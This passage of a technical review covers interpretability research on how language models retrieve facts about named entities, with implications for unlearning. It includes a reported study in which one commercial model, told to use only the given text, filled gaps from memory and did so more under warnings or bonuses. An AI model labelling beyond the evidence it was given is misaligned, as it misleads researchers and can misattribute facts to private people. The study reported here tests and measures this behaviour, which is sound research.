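The average is only an approximation. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows that it equals the best linear fit if the hidden states are Gaussian (bell-shaped), and that even the best linear fit misses any curvature in the later layers' computation. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the average and the best linear fit shrank towards the last layer, as did the error from curvature. The lens is therefore least reliable in the early layers, where enrichment happens, and is better suited to reading the result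 of a lookup than to observing the lookup itself.

Rohweder and colleagues adapted this method to names and called the result the entity lens. They put several reference entities of the same type (other countries, if the name is a country) into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and averaged the Jacobians from the name to the end of the prompt. In its simpler form, the lens is

$$\text{EL}(e) = \text{mean}_i\,[J_i\, s_e]$$

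where $s_e$ is the hidden state at the name under study and $J_i$ is the Jacobian for reference entity $i$.

A contrastive form replaces $s_e$ with $s_e - s_i$ to bring out what distinguishes an entity from others of its type, such as "vodka" or "Kremlin" rather than "Europe" for Russia. But the subtraction can hide an attribute that the reference entities share. In a test on 61 French speakers, the median rank of the token "French" was 47 when none of the reference people were French and 665 when all of them were. Without the subtraction, the ranks were 64 and 55.

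The words "is known for" come after the name, so they can't change the hidden state there, but they do affect what the lens extracts from it. A lens built on this prompt gives high scores to whatever an entity is noted for and low scores to attributes the model encodes but would rarely output. Rohweder and colleagues make this point about gender, which a hidden state may encode well even though people aren't known for it.

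For each relation, they found where the model's own answer ranked in the lens's list and took the median over all entities. They then compared this score with LRE faithfulness. In OLMo-3-7B, the two correlated at 0.7355 across the 28 relations, where 1 means both put the relations in the same order. The lens had no information about the relations, so the correlation suggests that an attribute is easy to extract mainly when the name already evokes it.

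They also checked prominence without a lens, by letting the model write freely about each entity from two general prompts and recording whether the correct answer appeared. The table shows nine of the relations.

| Attribute | Appears in free text | Correct answer in lens's top five | LRE faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country a city is in | 96% | 71% | 89% |
| Athlete's sport | 69% | 36% | 95% |
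| Country a landmark is in | 56% | 30% | 80% |
| Country's capital | 29% | 42% | 88% |
| Person's occupation | 25% | 12% | 71% |
| Company's headquarters | 23% | 2% | 54% |
| Country's currency | 20% | 3% | 40% |
| Person's father | 11% | 1% | 7% |
| Person's mother | 10% | 1% | 7% |

The model's own answer had a median rank of about 3 for a city's country, about 5,000 for a person's father and about 30,000 for a company's CEO. These ranks count against the claim that a model retrieves everything it knows about an entity as soon as it reads the name.

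The figures for parents are hard to interpret, though, because they cover nearly all of the roughly 1,000 people in the dataset, whether or not OLMo knows who their parents are. GPT-J, after seeing eight examples, could name only about 206 of 991 fathers. If OLMo is similar, much of the 1% reflects facts the model never learned. Using the model's own answers doesn't solve this, because some of them are guesses.

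### Other explanations for the correlation

Relations with few possible answers are easier for any formula to get right. When Rohweder and colleagues controlled for the average number of entities that share an answer, the correlation rose slightly, to 0.757. When they also controlled for how common the answer tokens are, it rose to 0.784. Eleven of the 28 relations concern people, but the correlation stayed between 0.70 and 0.80 when they left out one type of entity at a time.

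The result depends more on the model and the prompt. In six other models, the contrastive lens's correlation with faithfulness ranged from 0.43 to 0.69. The much simpler logit lens did better than either form of entity lens on GPT-J (0.47) and Qwen3 8B (0.79). Putting "Entity:" in front of the neutral prompt raised the contrastive lens's correlation on Qwen3 8B from 0.34 to 0.73. Frequency in the training data is also a serious rival explanation. The number of OLMo's training documents that mention an answer correlated with faithfulness at 0.57, and prominence may partly result from this frequency. Geva's attributes rate, which counts associations of every kind, correlated negatively with faithfulness (-0.40).

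The number of possible answers still distorts the results when it is very small or very large. The formula for a landmark's continent was 92% faithful, although the answer ranked only about 270th in the lens. There are so few continents that the formula can succeed even if the name doesn't strongly evoke the answer. Parents and CEOs have hundreds of possible answers, nearly all unique to one entity, and the formula fails almost completely for them. Uniqueness can't be the whole reason, since each capital also belongs to one country and the formula for capitals was 88% faithful.

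The lens and the LRE deal only with the first token of an answer, so uninformative first tokens also distort the results. When OLMo was asked where someone studied, its answer began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A formula that always gave "University" would therefore agree with the model 59% of the time. The university formula's faithfulness is also 59%, so that figure is no evidence that the model had retrieved where anyone studied.

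The hidden state at a name can also represent the wrong entity. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", apparently because of the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel. Partly because of such errors, the lens is a poor guide to individual facts. Within a single relation, the median correlation between an answer's rank in the lens and its rank under the formula was 0.235.

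Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, offer a likely reason for such mix-ups. For each layer, they trained one extra input vector that makes the model write out a whole name from only the hidden state at its last token. (They also call their tool the Entity Lens, but it is a different method.) It exactly recovered up to 65% of the names in a collection of news text, but only 9% of random three-token sequences. Names that are frequent in training data were easier to recover, and frequency mattered more than length.

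Models therefore seem to treat names as units, but for many names, especially rare ones, the last token doesn't hold the full name. When the model could also attend to the text, it recovered 93%. An engineer who tries to erase information about an obscure person by changing the hidden state at the surname may partly be erasing information about a better-known namesake.

### Many attributes in one vector

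Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, show mathematically how one vector can hold all of an entity's attributes and let a later question select among them. Their model is a transformer with a single layer. Every possible answer has a code $v$ made up of +1s and -1s, and the vector for a name stacks the codes of its answers to all $R$ relations:

$$x = (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_R)$$

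For a person, $v_1$ could stand for the birthplace and $v_2$ for the occupation. The word for the relation contributes only a number $j$, which specifies the attribute to return. Attention combines the two, and the MLP then computes for each block $\ell$

$$\max(0,\ v_\ell - f_\ell) - \max(0,\ -v_\ell - f_\ell)$$

where $f_\ell$ is 0 if $\ell = j$ and at least 2 otherwise. With $f_\ell = 0$, the expression returns $v_\ell$ unchanged. For all other blocks, subtracting 2 or more from +1 or -1 always gives a negative number, so both terms are zero. Adding up the blocks leaves only the requested answer.

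In this construction, the facts are in the vectors for the names, not in the MLP. Disabling the MLP would prevent the model from answering any question but would not remove the facts. For $N$ names, each vector needs only $6R\log_2 N + 1$ numbers, so its length grows slowly as names are added.

To see whether training finds a similar solution, Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 4,096 invented entities with random attributes. In models with enough capacity, a linear formula for each relation could recover almost every attribute from the name's vector. They then froze a trained model, drew new random facts and rewrote only the name vectors to encode them. The frozen MLP answered many questions about the new facts correctly, so it had learned to select an attribute rather than to store particular facts.

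In OLMo, similarly, a country's hidden state seems to contribute associations with both its capital and its largest city, and the constant $b$ in the LRE seems to select between them. Rohweder and colleagues tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia. The LRE for capitals gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 correct capitals when they replaced its country-dependent part, $\beta W s$, with the one from the LRE for largest cities and kept its own $b$. The constant alone gave none.

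The evidence that real models work this way is only correlational, as Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge. They trained linear probes on facts that each model knew and found that accuracy differed widely between relations. In Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B, the probes recovered the languages a person speaks about 85% of the time but the place of birth only 30% to 35% of the time. Their theory treats all facts as random and equally common, so it can't explain why prominent attributes are easier to recover.

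### What a low lens score means for removal

An attribute can score low at the name because it is weakly encoded there, encoded non-linearly, or absent. The lens can't distinguish these cases, which call for different removal methods.

Weak encoding is the most plausible explanation for the results in the middle of the table. A company's headquarters was in the lens's top five only 2% of the time, yet the LRE reproduced 54% of the model's answers. The eight worked examples before the name in the LRE prompts may account for part of that success, since they could have steered the lookup. But in GPT-J the formulas also worked on bare names, so the examples are probably not the whole explanation. A change that acts after the name leaves a weakly encoded fact in place, and an engineer who checks only the top of a lens's list will wrongly conclude that the fact is gone. A probe trained for that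 fact's relation is a better check.

A model can also use a fact that doesn't appear in the Jacobian lens. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, when continuing a passage with lines of equal length, broke its lines at about the right point although no numbers appeared in the lens. When the model was asked to state the length, numbers did appear, and altering the corresponding components changed its answer. Altering the same components during the continuation task had no effect on the line breaks. The paper also lists the recall of a single fact among the tasks that don't depend on what the lens reads. Deleting the components that the lens reads could therefore leave the fact usable.

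A company's CEO is the best candidate for an attribute that is encoded non-linearly. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that, because there are so many possible names, the model relies on a more complicated encoding that may involve several layers. A fact encoded this way would still be present at the company's name, so it would have to be removed upstream. But methods that delete particular directions from the hidden state could miss it, and a linear probe would not detect it before or after the change. The engineer would need a non-linear probe or a relearning test. However, failure with one linear method doesn't prove that an encoding is non-linear. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) introduces a different linear probe and finds that the relational properties it tests are encoded largely linearly.

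The CEO results could also mean that the attribute is absent from the name. The hidden state there would then identify the company, and the model would look up the CEO only after reading the question. Changing the early MLPs at the name might miss this later lookup, but changing later layers could remove the fact, because there would be no earlier copy. An intervention after the name is therefore most likely to remove the less prominent facts, if those facts are absent at the name and not just hard to read there.

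## What happens when the surrounding text is irrelevant or sets a date

The Google DeepMind team gave Pythia only an athlete's name, so no other text could affect the lookup. In ordinary use, names appear among other sentences. Two experiments from November 2026 vary the text that comes first, one using irrelevant text and the other a date that determines which answer is true.

Eager retrieval is automatic because it happens whether or not the task calls for it. It is context-invariant only if it also gives the same result whatever text came before. For example, a model could automatically retrieve a footballer's club every time it reads his name, but retrieve one club after "In 2010" and another after "In 2020".

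### An irrelevant opening

*The Intrusion Pathway* compares how five open-weight models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-2 XL) process a question, such as "The capital of Germany is", with and without an irrelevant opening. The opening is either a short statement such as "Computers are useful" or a Wikipedia passage of about 100 tokens.

The researchers measured enrichment by testing whether the MLP output at the last name token favours the entity's own attributes over another entity's. In simplified form, the score is

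$$\text{mean}_{t \in B_{\text{own}}}\,(u_t^{\top} m)\; -\; \text{mean}_{t \in B_{\text{other}}}\,(u_t^{\top} m)$$

Here $m$ is the MLP output, $u_t$ is the vector for token $t$ in the model's final step, $B_{\text{own}}$ is a list of words for the entity's attributes, and $B_{\text{other}}$ is a similar list for another entity. The subtraction cancels any general tendency to promote attribute words. The lists leave out the correct answer, so "Berlin" can't contribute to Germany's score, and a positive score must come from attributes that the question doesn't ask for.

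The score's peak across layers ranged from 0.073 in GPT-2 XL to 0.395 in Qwen when the lists came from a dataset of known facts, and from 0.040 to 0.329 when they came from Wikipedia. These values are small, but all their 95% confidence intervals lie above zero. The paper reports that an irrelevant opening left the score effectively unchanged, but it doesn't give the size of the difference.

The highest scores mostly came from late layers, such as layer 30 of 32 in Llama, whereas enrichment is supposed to happen early. This may be because the score is based on reading MLP outputs as vocabulary words, which tends to work better near the end of the network. To test the early layers, the researchers cancelled the early MLP outputs at the name. The logit of the right answer (the raw score from which the model computes its probability) fell by 3.10 to 5.46 without an opening and by 3.05 to 4.60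 with one, so the models depend on the early processing of "Germany" about equally in both cases. But cancelling an MLP output removes everything in it, not only the attributes.

### The right answer still loses support

We might expect an irrelevant opening to do no harm if the facts about Germany are still available, and some attention heads do mostly ignore it. In each model, the researchers picked the ten middle-layer heads that attend most strongly to an answer when the prompt states it, as in "Germany's capital city is Berlin". These heads gave 19% to 27% of their attention to a correct answer in such a sentence, but only about 1% to unrelated filler.

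But "Computers are useful" lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1. The table shows the average change, over all the factual questions, in the right answer's logit and in its margin over the highest-scoring alternative.

| Model | Logit, short opening | Lead, short opening | Logit, long opening | Lead, long opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.45 | −0.28 | −1.88 | −1.20 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.71 | −0.11 | −1.57 | −0.73 |
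| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.52 | +0.33 | −0.48 | −0.79 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.53 | −0.53 | −1.23 | −0.90 |
| GPT-2 XL | −0.38 | −0.32 | −1.72 | −1.26 |

Qwen is an exception because a short opening helped it. In Llama and Mistral, a short opening hurt the strongest competing answer nearly as much as the right one, so the right answer's lead shrank only a little. The long passages reduced the lead more.

One known effect of irrelevant text is contextual entrainment. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) reports that a model gives a higher logit to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. That could make "Berlin" less probable by raising the logits of other tokens, but it doesn't explain why the logit of "Berlin" itself falls.

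*The Intrusion Pathway* points to a small set of "intrusion heads" for this, which attend to the opening and support the right answer less when the opening is present. The material they copy from the opening promotes words like "Computers" but barely reduces support for the right answer. The loss comes from weaker support from the rest of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, these heads' direct support for the right answer fell by 2.95, and the material copied from the opening accounted for only 0.04 of that. In Llama, their support fell by only 0.06, so most of that model's loss must have another cause.

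When the researchers stopped about ten of these heads per model from attending to irrelevant text, the models recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy they had lost on four arithmetic and question-answering tests. The change acts only where the model produces its answer and doesn't affect how it processes the name. A weaker answer after unlearning is therefore poor evidence of a weaker lookup. An unlearning method could lower the probability of "Berlin" just by making a few heads attend less to "Germany".

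### Words that no question asks about

The irrelevant words provide a better test of automatic enrichment than the entities in the questions, because "The capital of Germany is" gives the relation before the entity, while nothing in the prompt asks about computers. The MLP outputs at the irrelevant words also favoured each word's own associations, such as other members of the same category, over those of a different irrelevant word. The difference was 0.110 to 0.386, about as large as for the entities in the questions.

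This is good evidence that enrichment is automatic, but mostly for ordinary words. Knowing that "springs" goes with other mechanical terms is different from knowing which sport a particular person plays. The researchers also tested "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They detected no comparable enrichment with factual attributes at the two names, probably because a first name alone doesn't identify anyone, so the model has nothing to look up. The decisive test would be to put a famous person's full name in a sentence that doesn't call for facts about that person.

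Language models also automatically process numbers that look like years. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how models choose a verb after phrases such as "In 1960 there", where "was" implies that 1960 is in the past. In OLMo2 7B, they found a single direction in the hidden state at the year's last token that controls the tense. When they replaced the component along this direction with the one from another year, the verb changed to match that year.

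They then took the replacement from four-digit numbers unrelated to dates. In early layers, the replacement still produced the expected tense more than 90% of the time. The model therefore seems to represent a number as a past or future year before it identifies the number as a year. In the earliest layers, though, the direction may reflect little more than the digits.

### Text that has to affect the lookup

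Retrieving the same attributes for a name in every context would often be a defect. "Georgia" names both a country and a US state, and only the surrounding text can show which one a writer means. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, compared the hidden states of such names across many sentences. In Llama 2 7B, the states for the two Georgias were mixed before the first layer and clearly separate by layer 8.

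The method makes the separation look easier than it is in normal reading. Sakata and colleagues gave the model each sentence twice and used the second mention of the name, so the model had already seen the words that follow the name. On a first reading, the model could use only the words before it.

A date is a different case because it changes which fact is correct about the same person. Cristiano Ronaldo, for example, played for Real Madrid in 2010 and for Juventus in 2020. *Does Time Have Its Place?* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) identified a few attention heads that matter for dated facts but not for timeless ones. Switching off one such head in Phi-3 mini lowered the average probability of the right dated answer from 35.4% to 26.0% and left timeless facts unaffected. Switching off two heads in Llama 2 7B had a smaller effect, lowering it from 29.7% to 25.6%. These results don't show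 how a date makes the model favour one answer over another.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, traced how information about the date moves through the network. Their prompts have the form "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", with years from 2010 to 2020. They call this task anchored factual recall, where the anchor is the expression that determines which answer is true. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Ministral 8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had retrained. For each model, they kept only entities for which it answered correctly for at least two years whose correct answers differ.

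One experiment used attention knockout to block the date from different parts of the prompt, nine layers at a time. Blocking it from the name in early to middle layers made the right answer less probable, as did blocking it from the last position from the middle layers onwards. Blocking it from the words in between, such as "played", had little effect. The date therefore influences the answer both through the name and directly.

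### How a date changes the name

To test how the date affects the hidden state at the name, Niwa and colleagues ran a prompt with one year and replaced the hidden state at the last token of the name with the one from a prompt with another year. In the Ronaldo example, this means running the 2020 prompt with the hidden state for "Ronaldo" from the 2010 prompt. The swap raised the logit of the answer for the inserted year and lowered the logit of the answer for the original year. The logits of answers that were true in other years hardly changed.

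The team tested whether the hidden state carries only the label "2010" or also something specific to Ronaldo. They averaged the difference between two years' hidden states across the names of other people and organisations, then added this general shift to the hidden state at the name under test. They also blocked the rest of the question from accessing the date. The true hidden state recovered 24% to 38% of the difference between the two years' answers, while the general shift recovered at most 10%, so most of the change was specific to the entity.

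Earlier experiments could not reveal this kind of eager retrieval. By the end of the name, the model has computed something specific to Ronaldo in 2010, before the prompt indicates that the question is about his team. This could be the club itself, or a representation of Ronaldo at that time that later layers use to retrieve the club. The patching experiment doesn't distinguish between the two.

The relation then determines which attention heads read from the name. The team selected the 10% of heads whose attention to the name changed most with the relation and deleted what those heads read from the name. This displaced 52% to 67% of the originally correct answers, compared with 8% to 12% when the team deleted the contributions of comparable random heads.

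### How the answer position reads the date itself

To isolate the direct route, Niwa and colleagues took the information that the last position reads from "2010" and added it to the run with 2020. This moved the model's answer preference 37% to 49% of the way from its 2020 value to its 2010 value. The same addition had almost no effect when they held the MLP outputs at the last position fixed. The date information alone doesn't favor an answer until late MLPs have processed it.

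The effects of the two routes roughly add up, and neither route grows stronger when the other is weakened. Together they account for 69% to 90% of the date's influence. When only one route was open at a time, each helped in 73% to 82% of the cases where at least one did. That share fell to 42% to 66% when an improvement had to be more than marginal to count.

How much of the combined effect came through the name depended on the kind of fact. The share was 64% to 75% for political and other offices and 20% to 46% for sports teams. Even the Ronaldo example may therefore rely more on the direct route than on the changed representation of his name.

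Removing a dated fact requires dealing with both routes. The direct route carries the date but not the player's career, so the late MLPs presumably combine the date with information retrieved at the name. If so, removing every club from the information retrieved at the name would disable both routes. If only the preference for Real Madrid in 2010 were removed, the model could still use "2010" at the last position to restore some of that preference.

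These results cover English prompts from one dataset, in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the date always came before the name. When the date comes after the name, the causal mask prevents date information from reaching the name's token positions. Each prompt also began with five completed examples of other dated facts, which may have led the models to combine names with dates more than they would in ordinary text.

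A date in the prompt can also affect some lookups but not others, changing what a model states while leaving a related association from training almost unchanged. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a model in its prompt that it was a different year. When asked the year, the model gave the new one in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by its choice of verb tense changed as intended in only 1.7%.

### Filling gaps from memory

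If retrieval is automatic, a model that reads a famous name may use facts it was supposed to ignore. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested this with text labelling, a common task in social science. Suppose a text names a famous actor without mentioning her work, and the model has to record the occupation that the text states or implies. "Actor" would be true but unsupported by the text. Wang and Song call such an answer a memory shortcut.

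The test used short texts that gave ordinary people the names of 995 people whose English Wikipedia pages are among the most viewed. In one version, the text contradicted what the model learned about the famous person, for example by describing a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. In another, it mentioned only something irrelevant, such as a community choir. The instructions were to use only the text and to answer "cannot determine" where it gave no evidence.

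Each text also appeared with up to four control names. A control name shared the famous person's first name, shared their surname, differed from their full name by one small edit, or was an unrelated invented name. Any difference in results between the famous name and the invented one should therefore come from information stored in the model about the famous person.

The three commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, knew enough about most of the public figures to fill the gaps. When asked about the name alone, they recognised 93% to 99% of the figures. For those, they gave the right occupation 91% to 93% of the time, the right age bracket 97% to 99% and the right country 87% to 88%.

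When the text contradicted this knowledge, no model ever gave a remembered answer under the standard instructions. When the text didn't mention the person's occupation, age or country, Claude and Gemini still never gave a remembered answer for those attributes. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered answer more often for famous names than for invented ones, by 17.0 percentage points for occupation, 14.9 for age bracket and 6.8 for country. For example, when told only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a vegetable garden, it classified her occupation as entertainment.

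Of the 359 unsupported labels that GPT-5.6 Luna gave to famous names, 354 were true of the famous person, so checking them against an encyclopedia would have revealed almost no errors. But the text might be about a private person with the same name. The label would then be false, which is a problem for personal-data law as well as for research.

The effect seems to come from knowledge of the particular person rather than the sound of the name. Sharing only a first name or surname with a celebrity had no effect, and a nearly identical name produced shortcuts about 1% of the time. For occupation, the effect was 30.7 points for people with sustained public attention and 7.3 points for those who drew a spike of attention in a single month.

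The wording of the task mattered too. A warning that inaccurate annotators would lose their place on the project raised the occupation effect from 17.0 to 25.7 points, and a bonus for specific answers raised it to 29.3. The warning was meant to demand accuracy, but a model can give accurate answers by using facts that the text doesn't contain.

The perfect record under contradiction is probably partly due to the instructions and the short, clear texts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) tested 31 models on conflicts between a prompt and memorised facts, and found that the phrasing of the question alone could change the share of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points. Using the logit lens, it also found that a model's preference for memory or the prompt becomes readable mainly in late layers. This would fit a model that retrieves the remembered fact early and only later selects which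 source to use.

### Silence does not mean that nothing was retrieved

Wang and Song observed only the models' answers, so the zeros for Claude and Gemini don't show that these models retrieved nothing. Another part of the study suggests that Gemini did retrieve something. The models rated job applicants' leadership from 1 to 10, using notes that mentioned only hobbies. A famous name raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points from a baseline of 1.08, although the name had no apparent effect on its occupation and age labels. GPT-5.6 Luna's ratings rose by 0.22, but the increase did not clearly replicate in the held-out confirmation data. Claude's ratings did not change.

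Automatic retrieval could explain Gemini's higher ratings, since the task didn't call for information about the celebrity's career. The ratings don't prove that retrieval occurred, because the model might associate a familiar name with importance without retrieving any particular fact.

Two safeguards eliminated GPT-5.6 Luna's shortcuts for occupation, age and country. One replaced the name with a placeholder, so the model never read the name and had nothing to look up. The other reminded the model that the person might share a name with a public figure and was not that figure. A reminder that comes after the name can't change the hidden states there, so any facts the model retrieved at the name are still present. The reminder also made the model overcautious. Its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7% in texts whose pronouns made the answer clear.

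### How much of the claim survives

The claim that retrieval ignores context is best supported when the surrounding text is irrelevant to the entity. Even then, the evidence is a coarse measure of association, which could stay constant while an individual fact became harder to read out. The claim is false when earlier text determines which entity a name refers to or which period of a person's life is meant. The model still retrieves attributes before it processes the question, but which attributes it retrieves depends on that earlier text.

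Surrounding text complicates any test of whether a model has lost a fact. A probe trained on "Cristiano Ronaldo" without a date might mainly detect his most prominent club and miss another that becomes readable only after "In 2010". An engineer who wanted to remove his whole career would have to test the name after a range of dates, and also with the date after the name, where only later positions can use it. Tests with irrelevant openings, such as a sentence about computers, are also useful because these openings can weaken an answer without removing the fact. A successful removal has to weaken the answer more than they do.

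## Single neurons and backup routes for the same entity

Two 2026 studies suggest very different prospects for finding and removing a fact at its source. One found that a single early neuron can control access to facts about a popular entity, at least in one model. The other found that models can usually compute the same fact through more than one set of layers, so a fact might survive the loss of any one set.

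### Finding a neuron for one entity

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for "entity cells", MLP neurons that respond to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it. The idea comes from neuroscience, where a "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person. The researchers used 200 popular entities from PopQA, a public collection of questions about people, places, films and other things, and worked mostly with Qwen2.5 7B.

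They gave the model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump" and recorded how active each MLP neuron was at the last name token. Some neurons are always more active than others, so they converted each activation to $z$, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the neuron's average on 399 unrelated prompts. They then ranked all neurons by a stability score:

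$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron whose $z$ averages 10 across the prompts scores about 100 if the standard deviation is 1 and about 20 if it is 5. The top-ranked neuron is the candidate cell for that entity.

For 99% of the entities, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5 of the model's 28. The ranking covered all layers, but its score rewards stability, which probably favours early layers because hidden states there depend less on the preceding text. Yona and colleagues also warn that they used only two prompts per entity, which can make individual results unstable. The ranking alone is therefore weak evidence for entity cells, and the case for them depends on experiments that change these neurons.

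### Turning the neuron down and up

The top candidate for Barack Obama was a neuron in layer 2. Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by −3 and measured how well the model still recalled facts about him, on a scale where 1 is normal recall. The score fell to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, they found 131 neurons whose suppression substantially reduced recall for the associated entity without disrupting the model in general. These included neurons for 26 of the 48 people and 56 of the 82 places.

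Yona and colleagues conclude that these neurons are necessary for recall, but their test doesn't establish that. Multiplying by 0 would have removed the neuron's contribution. Multiplying by −3 subtracts three times that contribution from the hidden state, which could cancel information about Obama that other neurons supply. The test shows that the neuron can block recall, but the model might still recall facts about Obama without it.

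The injection test checks whether activating the neuron is enough to bring the facts back. The researchers replaced the name with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", and gave "X" the average hidden state of many entities. They then set just one neuron to a value based on its activation for the real name. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most probable tokens.

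Even with the real name, the model answered only 109 of 262 questions correctly. On those 109, activating the right neuron produced a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% for either the average hidden state alone or another entity's neuron. Using the top five neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity. The researchers chose the best strength for each entity from a range of up to 200 times the normal deviation, so the 63.3% is probably optimistic, but the difference from the controls is still very large.

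The neuron seems to represent the entity more than a particular spelling. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same top neuron. "FBI" and its full form also shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. After ordinary instruction tuning, the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities.

But some entities share a neuron. Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same one, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, so these neurons may respond to that word rather than the full name. Suppressing the neuron for Atlético could therefore also damage the model's recall of facts about the city.

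The results are also much weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall for the control entity. The newer Qwen3 8B has early candidate neurons too, but the evidence that they control recall is weaker than in Qwen2.5. Yona and colleagues report that coverage is better for popular entities, and all 200 test entities were well known. The method may therefore be least useful for private individuals, who have the strongest reasons to ask for removal.

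### Two routes to "German"

Hochman and colleagues studied one fact at a time instead of one entity. For each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they used 2,000 prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. For each prompt, they looked for a minimal attribute-computation path, a set of layers that is enough to get from the name to the right answer, but not if any layer is removed.

The first step was to lock the name, which means freezing its hidden states after a given layer. Locking the name in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" at too early a layer made the model produce something unhelpful, such as "The". In the paper's example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which locking still gives "German".

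They used a second operation, isolating, to find out which of the earlier layers matter. They ran the same prompt with "Bill Gates", for which the answer is "English", and saved the hidden states at his name. They then passed Merkel's name through only a few chosen layers and filled the skipped layers with the states for Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers for this fact. Jumping from the name's starting vector straight to layer 5 gave "English", but jumping to layer 4 gave "German". Layer 4 therefore became the first step, and the search could jump from there to layer 8.

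On average, the attribute was available by layer 4.6 in Llama and layer 8.0 in Qwen3, although a few cases took until layer 15 or 20. "Available" means only that the name needs no more processing, and later positions may still do part of the lookup. Most of the prompts also give the relation before the name, so the request may have triggered the lookup.

The average path had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen3, counting the starting vector. A third of Llama's paths and more than three quarters of Qwen3's skipped at least one layer. Hochman and colleagues conclude that no single layer holds a given fact. When they supplied only the path's final hidden state and took everything before it from the other entity, Llama still gave the right answer in about 56% of cases and Qwen3 in 44%. In the remaining cases, the models also needed information from earlier layers at the name, so a probe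 or an edit at one layer could miss something the model uses.

When the search continued beyond the layer where the attribute normally becomes available, it found a different path in 80.1% of cases in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen3. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, on average at layer 13.9 in Llama and layer 18.1 in Qwen3. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path worked with the end of the other. The search always took the longest possible jump and didn't try every combination, so there are probably more routes than it found.

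The exact depth of the alternative paths depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own earlier states instead of those for Gates, the paths ended even later, at layers 17.7 and 20.9. More importantly, they don't know whether the models use the deeper paths in a normal run. These paths may be remnants of training that work only when given the right input.

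### When a model seems to repair itself

Earlier work suggested that models compensate for damage. *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons* (2023) reported that separate sets of neurons can store the same fact, so only one set needs to be active. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) removed attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual prompts. A later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, and late MLP layers that normally suppress the top answer suppressed it less. For removed layers in the middle of the network, these changes restored about 70% of the lost logit.

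McGrath and colleagues measured this at the last position of the prompt, so their result concerns extraction, not the lookup at the name. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found similar self-repair for single attention heads in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between prompts.

Deleting a neuron can lower the score of the right answer by less than expected even when no backup mechanism takes over. Suppose one neuron adds 5 to the score, and a later neuron responds to it by subtracting 2. Deleting the first neuron also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 3 instead of 5. The difference of 2 could be mistaken for a backup mechanism repairing 40% of the loss.

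Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair is generally of this kind. They asked four models whether factual statements were true and found one or two neurons per model that carry just over half of the verdict. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal in these neurons, where 1 is normal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. The contribution of a later component $r$ was close to a straight line:

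$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is the component's contribution without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of these had a negative $\gamma_r$, so they opposed the signal even in the undamaged model.

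This is a good explanation for much of what McGrath and colleagues observed, especially in the late MLPs. It doesn't account for the alternative paths, because the isolating test shows that deeper layers can produce "German" even when most of the usual layers carry information about Bill Gates. Such backups are not universal. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the components that four models use for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, and searched again with the same method. It found no compact backup in any model, but could not rule out one spread over many components.

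### Access is not storage

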